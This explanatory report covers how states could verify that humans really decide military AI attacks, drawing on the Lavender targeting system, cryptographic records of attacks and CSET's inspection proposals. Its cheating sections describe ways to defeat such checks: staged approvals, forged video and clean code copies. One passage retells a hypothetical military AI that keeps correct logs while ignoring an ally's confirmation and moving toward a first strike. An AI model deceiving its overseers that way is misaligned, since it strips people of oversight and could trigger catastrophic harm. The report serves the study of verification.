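The US Air Force is developing uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside piloted fighters. The Lieber Institute describes a February 2026 test in which one of them, the YFQ-42A, flew for four hours using Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software. An operator on the ground gave high-level commands, which the software interpreted and carried out. The operator could step in at any time.

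The account is unusually clear about the division of work, and it describes the flight as semi-autonomous. But it doesn't include the number of commands or interventions, so readers can't tell whether the operator said "patrol this area" once and watched for four hours or sent a new heading every two minutes. The account mentions no jamming, decoys or weapons fired.

A single successful flight provides almost no statistical evidence of reliability, since it shows with 95% confidence only that the software would succeed on at least 5% of such flights. The Air Force has much more evidence, including simulation records and ground-test data. In April it asked Congress for nearly $1 billion to buy the first group of aircraft, but outsiders can't tell how much the unpublished data contributed to that request.

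In another test that month, a Northrop Grumman aircraft switched between three companies' software during a three-hour flight. This was good evidence that the Air Force can replace one supplier's software with another's. Outsiders assessing future tests may therefore have to ask which software was flying the aircraft.

### What reaches the public

In the US, the best public source on weapons tests used to be the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over weapons that failed in use, and required it to publish unclassified reports. According to CBS News, no weapon can go into full production without the office's approval, but POGO says the office's duty covers only programmes above certain costs and any others that officials designate. A cheap attack drone could easily fall below the cost threshold.

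In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's testing-oversight office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He called some of its work redundant and said it slowed the delivery of weapons to soldiers (Military Times (2025)). Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) puts the previous staff at 94, while CBS News counts 118 civilians and congressional auditors count 126 civilian posts. The figures probably differ because some include vacancies.

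Those auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the effects in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June. A letter to Hegseth from members of Congress, released by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), quotes the detailed findings:

- The office now oversees 173 programmes, down from 265. GAO attributes the reduction to several factors, so the staff cuts may not explain all of it.
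- Remaining staff have taken on more programmes, some in fields they don't know well.
- For about two months they had no access to the central store of test data, which a contractor managed.
- The office oversees only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition.

GAO concluded that the changes raise the risk of soldiers receiving weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". For outsiders, the main concern is the lack of documentation, because a smaller office makes it less likely that anyone independent will record a weapon's flaws. Major projects have also left the list. According to an October 2025 letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, they include the Army's new assault aircraft, which is intended to replace some of its Black Hawk helicopters.

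The August 2026 letter also states that all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. Its writers oppose the cuts, but anyone could check whether the reports were missing by visiting the site.

Germany's parliament has more control over purchases, since it must approve any military contract above €25 million, but that doesn't make the evidence public. The Financial Times obtained the contract papers that went to the budget committee, and Resilience Media notes that the papers didn't show how many drones the army was buying. The hit counts came from unnamed officials, and the count of missing software functions came from a leaked presentation.

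Leaks may be selective. With contracts worth hundreds of millions of euros at stake, a competitor or a disappointed official has a reason to pass on only the bad results. People who saw the same trial may also disagree. Accounts differ, for example, on whether a Virtus battery caught fire in the air over Kenya or on impact. Still, without the leaks the public would have had little beyond Helsing's claims of nearly 100% and Breuer's 90%.

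The German army declined to discuss the October results, citing security. Armies have good reason to hide the conditions in which a drone fails, because an enemy would try to create them, but much less reason to hide the number of launches, the software version and the number of human inputs.

### Does fielding teach more than testing?

Hegseth's supporters and many drone makers argue that long trials waste time because, by the time a test office finishes its report, the enemy has changed its jamming and the maker has changed the software. They also say soldiers at the front find faults that testers on a range would not think to look for. Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* said the cuts could get weapons to soldiers sooner, but at the risk of losing an independent check.

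Helsing's earlier drone, the HF-1, supports the argument for speed. A sergeant near Pokrovsk told DW that it performed poorly at first, but that Helsing responded to crews' feedback and it had since hit more than 50% of its targets there. The HX-2 also showed problems in Ukraine with its catapult, video and camera, after scoring near-perfectly on the ranges. An official at the British defence ministry told Resilience Media that it was "refreshing" to see real range tests instead of claims that nobody can easily verify.

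Combat exposes faults, but it is a poor way to measure reliability or autonomy, and soldiers suffer the consequences when a system fails. Crews choose their targets and weather, so their results may not show how the system performs in other conditions. When a drone is lost behind enemy lines, so are any records it hasn't transmitted. Showing 90% reliability with 95% confidence takes 29 flights in a row without a failure, and if the maker updates the software after every ten flights, no version flies that often.

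The feedback also goes mainly to the manufacturer. DW's crew had found several shortcomings, which they would not make public but discussed with Helsing in a private support chat. That may well produce a better drone, but it leaves a buyer in another country, or a member of parliament, with only the manufacturer's account of what went wrong.

Germany's contracts try to get some of both. Development, testing and preparation for use partly overlap, soldiers take part early, and the army can end a contract if a drone fails to meet defined criteria. To learn about autonomy as well, the army would have to keep one software version unchanged for the 29 or 46 launches, with the link cut and the inputs logged, while newer versions went to the front.

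## When a state says that a human decides, how could that be checked?

A log of every press of an "approve" button can prove that a person took part in an attack, but not that the person exercised any judgement. An officer may approve whatever the software proposes because there is no time to check it, or because the screen shows nothing to check it against. To establish whether a human decided, an outsider would need to check at least four other things, all of which an army could manipulate.

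| What to check | Why it matters | How an army could look good without real judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Nobody can weigh evidence in an instant | Leave each case open on the screen while officers do something else |
| Information shown | An officer who sees only a name and a score can't spot a mistake | Display pages of data that nobody has time to read |
| Refusal rate | Officers who check a fallible system should sometimes refuse | Refuse a few cases at random |
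| Power to stop | Approval means little if the officer can't prevent or halt the attack | Provide a stop button and discipline anyone who uses it |

The time a person takes to approve an attack is the easiest sign of human control to measure, but also the easiest to misread. A ship's crew may have only seconds to approve firing at an incoming missile. In a planned air strike, a 20-second approval might follow a day's work by other analysts, or it might be the only time a person looked at the evidence. To tell which, an outsider would have to add up the time everyone spent examining it.

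The refusal rate is more useful if the software's error rate is known. Suppose the software is wrong about 100 of every 1,000 people it recommends as targets, and officers refuse 10 of the 1,000 recommendations. Even if all 10 refusals were correct, the officers approved 90 mistakes. A high refusal rate would not prove good judgement either, since officers who tossed a coin would refuse about 500. An inspector could learn more by planting known mistakes in an exercise and counting how many the officers caught.

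### Lavender and the 20 seconds

The best-known account of nominal human approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli military system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to armed groups. The journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of it in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call on 3 April 2024. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and worked directly with AI systems that generated targets. They said that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

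Lavender recommended people as targets, officers approved them, and the military then located and bombed them. Because Lavender did not fire on anyone itself, it was not an autonomous weapon under any definition that requires the system to engage the target, though it would qualify for the closer oversight that Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose.

One officer said they spent about 20 seconds on each target at that stage and handled dozens a day. The check was mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that speed, 60 targets would take 20 minutes, so the number of cases alone doesn't explain the haste, though other duties might.

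The sources put Lavender's error rate at about 10%, based on a manual check of several hundred of its recommendations. If the sample was 300 people, the true rate could be between about 7% and 14% from sampling error alone. How the checkers defined an error probably matters more, because the sources said the system sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to an armed group. Ten per cent of the 37,000 people on the list is 3,700, though the sources did not say that the military attacked everyone on it. Checking that a target was male would have caught very few of Lavender's mistakes.

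The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Officers in a hurry can ignore such a rule, so the rule does not disprove the officers' account. The time spent per target and the number of targets rejected would be better evidence, but the denial included neither.

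Later reporting has supported part of the story. In April 2024 the Guardian reported on a recording of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence officer described using machine learning to find unknown members of armed groups. In December 2024 the Washington Post reported that Lavender gave people a percentage score. In April 2025 the New York Times reported that Israel had used Lavender at the start of the war to help choose targets. The military's claim that it had no such system is now hard to believe.

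The 20-second and 10% figures still seem to come from *+972*'s sources. The Guardian published similar details the same day, but its report was not independent confirmation because Abraham had shared the six officers' accounts with the newspaper.

### Sealing a record of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed a way to check human control after an attack. Their treaty would ban autonomous weapons but allow remotely operated ones, as long as an accountable person chose each target and ordered each attack. Altmann added details in 2024. The scheme has six steps:

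1. The operator's console records the video and other data on the screen, the operator's hands on the controls, and every command. It also records who the operator and the commander are. The recording runs from just before someone selects the target until shortly after the order to attack.
2. The weapon separately records what it did, such as launching a missile, and when.
3. A device on the console calculates a fingerprint of the console's record and adds the time. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because inspectors know exactly how it works.
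4. The console sends this fingerprint to a second glass box on the weapon, which also stores a fingerprint of the weapon's own record.
5. Inspectors from an international organisation collect the fingerprints on regular visits. The army keeps the records.
6. Months later, the inspectors ask for the records of certain attacks, which they choose at random or because something looked suspicious. They check the records against the fingerprints.

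The fingerprint, which engineers call a cryptographic hash, is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the file. Even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different code. With SHA-256, a common method, the code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The code is the same length however long the file is, and CSET used the method to calculate a 64-character code for the whole Book of Genesis.

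Suppose an operator approved an attack four seconds after the target appeared on the screen, and inspectors collected the fingerprint of the video record in March. The army later edits the clock in the video so that the operator seems to have taken 40 seconds. When the inspectors ask for the record in October and calculate its fingerprint, they get a different code from the one they collected in March. They can't tell what the army changed, but they know that this is not the original record.

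Comparing the console's times with the weapon's provides another check. If the console logged the order to attack at 14:03:20.0 and the weapon fired at 14:03:20.4, the order could have caused the shot. If the weapon fired at 14:03:19.8, it couldn't have, provided the clocks agreed.

### How an army could cheat

A fingerprint shows only that nobody has changed the record since the glass box sealed it, and the record could be staged. An army could let software choose the targets and pay a clerk to press the button whenever a light came on, and the cameras would show a person pressing the button. It could also feed old video to the console. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave an order. They suggest storing the operator's and commander's identity codes in physical keys, without which the weapon won't work. Inspectors could also compare the console's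 video with the weapon's own data, so a forger would have to make both consistent before the glass boxes sealed them.

The clerk is a harder case, because the clerk really did approve the attack. But the record would contain the time taken and the information on the screen, so inspectors could see, for example, if the clerk had approved 50 attacks in a row within two seconds each. They would then need a standard for deciding whether that was enough. Gubrud and Altmann propose a strict one, under which the commander must be able to tell combatants from civilians "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data", and must otherwise hold fire. If *+972*'s sources are right, approvals of Lavender's targets would fail this test. Many ordinary drone strikes might fail it too, because modern cameras process almost every image before a person sees it.

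An army could also attack with weapons that have no glass box, and random checks of the records would not reveal this. If 2% of the recorded attacks lacked a genuine human decision, inspectors who examined 150 records at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of those attacks. But if the army used unregistered drones for its autonomous attacks, the records would not include them.

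Altmann would rely on other evidence, including inspections of bases, observation of military exercises, witnesses and internet searches. Investigators could also examine wreckage. Suspicious signs in a battle would include very fast reactions, or a swarm that split into more independent groups than the army could have operators for. If witnesses filmed a drone strike and the inspectors had no fingerprint from that time, the army would have to explain the gap, though it could still say the enemy carried out the strike.

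Drones that destroy themselves when they attack are a further problem, because inspectors can't recover their glass boxes. Altmann suggests having these drones send their data to the control station just before they attack, and having the station calculate both fingerprints. This removes the most useful feature of the scheme, a second record outside the control room. It also requires a working radio link when the enemy is most likely to be jamming it. Many of the drones now in use in Ukraine are of this kind, and Altmann says that the rules for them still need to be devised.

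On secrecy, Altmann replies that armies already record remotely controlled attacks and would keep those recordings in their own hands. They would hand over a selected record only when it no longer affected the fighting, probably within about a year. He also argues that an enemy who stole the inspectors' database would learn nothing useful. That is true of the fingerprints, but the database also contains the time of each attack, which would show how many attacks the army made with these weapons and when. The recordings would reveal more, such as how well the drone's camera works at night, and the army might still be using the same camera a year later.

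The delay is also a problem. The American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, whom CSET quotes, wanted verification to reveal a serious violation in time for the other side to respond. A record that arrives a year later may be useful in court, but it is too late to help an army that a swarm has already defeated.

This scheme is less vulnerable to software changes made after an inspection, because it checks attacks instead of weapons. If an army turned on an autonomous mode the day after the inspectors left, its next attack would still need a matching record of a human order. Gubrud and Altmann add that an effective autonomous weapon would need extensive testing, which would be difficult to hide. This argument was more persuasive in 2013 than it is now, because an army can now test much of the same software openly for use in terminal guidance.

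Altmann says that researchers still need to study cheating systematically and build and test the equipment. The scheme also covers only uncrewed weapons. If the pilot of a crewed aircraft bombed a house because Lavender had recommended the person inside as a target, a glass box would have nothing to record. To check such cases, a treaty would have to require records in the office where officers approve the names, including each recommendation, the evidence on the screen and the reasons for any refusal.

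### Inspecting the weapon before it flies

CSET proposes partial inspections that would check in advance whether software could give the order to fire. On a drone, inspectors would open the system that releases the weapons and trace where it gets its commands. If a command could come from a part they can't inspect, they would have to assume that AI might have sent it.

Designers could protect the weapon's release system with a gate that accepts the command to fire only from a human operator's controls. The gate's code could be short enough for an inspector to understand. CSET admits that most current weapons are not built this way and that changing them would take years.

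One version of the gate would let AI send target coordinates to the release system but block it from sending the command to fire. An inspector could confirm that a drone with this gate never fires without a person, but the clerk could still approve whatever the software had chosen. The inspection would verify where a command comes from, which is only part of what a state means when it says that a human decides.

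To detect changes after an inspection, CSET suggests taking a fingerprint of the weapon's code and checking it again later. A device on the weapon could calculate the fingerprint regularly and transmit it to an observer. But any update changes the fingerprint, whether it is harmless or forbidden. An army that updated its drones every few weeks would need a new inspection each time, or the inspectors would have to get used to mismatches. A state might also cheat by giving the device a clean copy of the code to measure while the drone ran a different version.

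The simplest check CSET proposes is to look for AI chips in the parts that control weapons. CSET calls this check blunt, because small drones may be able to run AI on ordinary processors, but recommends it as a first step.

### Proposals from 2026

In June 2026, Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* argued that AI gives inspectors no physical signal to measure. The article closely follows *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), an International Conference on Machine Learning paper by Fujimoto and Benz, two researchers at a US national laboratory. They give the example of two similar Soviet missiles, only one of which a 1987 treaty banned. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz write that no comparable method can detect what an AI system might do before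 it acts. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks can't yet provide evidence that other experts would all accept.

This is a strong objection to certifying a weapon's software in advance. It applies much less to Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, which would establish what a person did in an attack that has already happened. CSET does propose using a monitor on the weapon to measure one physical signal, the faint radiation a computer emits as it runs code. But a change in the radiation would show only that the code might have changed, and inspectors would still have to work out what any new code did.

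Help Net Security also describes how a system could produce a perfect record and still mislead people. In its example, a military command system keeps correct security logs and confirms orders with an ally's system, but disregards the confirmation in its internal reasoning and moves towards a first strike. Similarly, if software chose which evidence to show an officer before recommending a target, a sealed record of the screen would be genuine, but the officer might have seen only evidence that supported an attack. Inspectors would also need the evidence that the software left out.

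The article recommends that states first agree on what to share, such as code, training data and logs, with protections for secrets. It also suggests monitoring how much computing power each country uses for military AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses such monitoring and cites Baker, who is more optimistic than Fujimoto and Benz. Baker argues that, with some preparation, verification would be no harder than the problems states managed in nuclear arms control. That may be right for the largest AI models, which need huge data centres. But monitoring computing power would not help much with a drone whose target-recognition software runs on a computer that costs a few hundred dollars, and it can't show whether an officer read the evidence before approving a strike.

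### What states decided in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028. States will decide whether to make it binding only after that.

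The decision does not appear to cover verification. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how its wording became weaker on the last night of the talks. At about 2 am, the draft called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, it called on them only to "elaborate" one and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions, reportedly because Russia objected. Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, and the talks were private. But ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also gives "elaborate" as the agreed word.

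The experts will build on a report that their group adopted by consensus on 4 September. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised it for diplomats the following week, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). He listed a description of the weapons, the application of existing law, a requirement for control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. He did not mention inspections or records of attacks.

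The report, like the June draft, does not describe a weapon as autonomous when people have determined the specific group of targets. Before the report was adopted, the chair explained that people must have picked out the group, such as a particular formation, themselves. Choosing a class of targets and letting the weapon find members of it is not enough, according to a United Nations transcript. A commander who sent a Harpy to look for enemy radars therefore could not claim to have selected the radar it hit. The chair also said that the report's description depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. Inspectors would find that capability very hard to establish in advance.

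The main states took the following positions, according to the transcripts, JURIST and The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

| State | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Preferred voluntary norms to a treaty |
| Russia | Existing law is enough, and each state should choose its own form of human control |
| Israel | Opposed binding rules |
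| Turkey | Opposed a binding instrument, and any reading of the September report that would require sharing source code or training data |
| China | Supported developing rules within the convention, under a mandate acceptable to all |
| United Kingdom | Wanted to continue within the convention and keep broad support |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Proposed negotiating a binding protocol |

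Russia's position would make human control almost impossible to check. If each state chooses its own form of control, an army could define it as a 20-second approval, and a record of each approval would prove that it had complied. Turkey's position would rule out most of CSET's inspections but allow Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, which doesn't require states to share their code.

Around 100 states favoured binding rules, but the convention works by consensus, so any member can block them. Supporters of a treaty disagree about whether verification has to come first. Help Net Security maintains that verification must work before any agreement can depend on it. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on blinding lasers and expanding bullets, although neither ban includes any means of verification. But those weapons offer an army little advantage, whereas an autonomous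 swarm might decide a battle. Altmann also notes that governments have sometimes used supposed problems with verification as a pretext for opposing treaties.

A state that wants its claim to be believed could start providing evidence without a treaty. Altmann suggests that armies deposit digital fingerprints of their attack records with an intermediary that both sides trust, which could later confirm that a released record was genuine. The army would still choose which records to release, so it could hide its worst attacks, but it could no longer edit the released records without detection.
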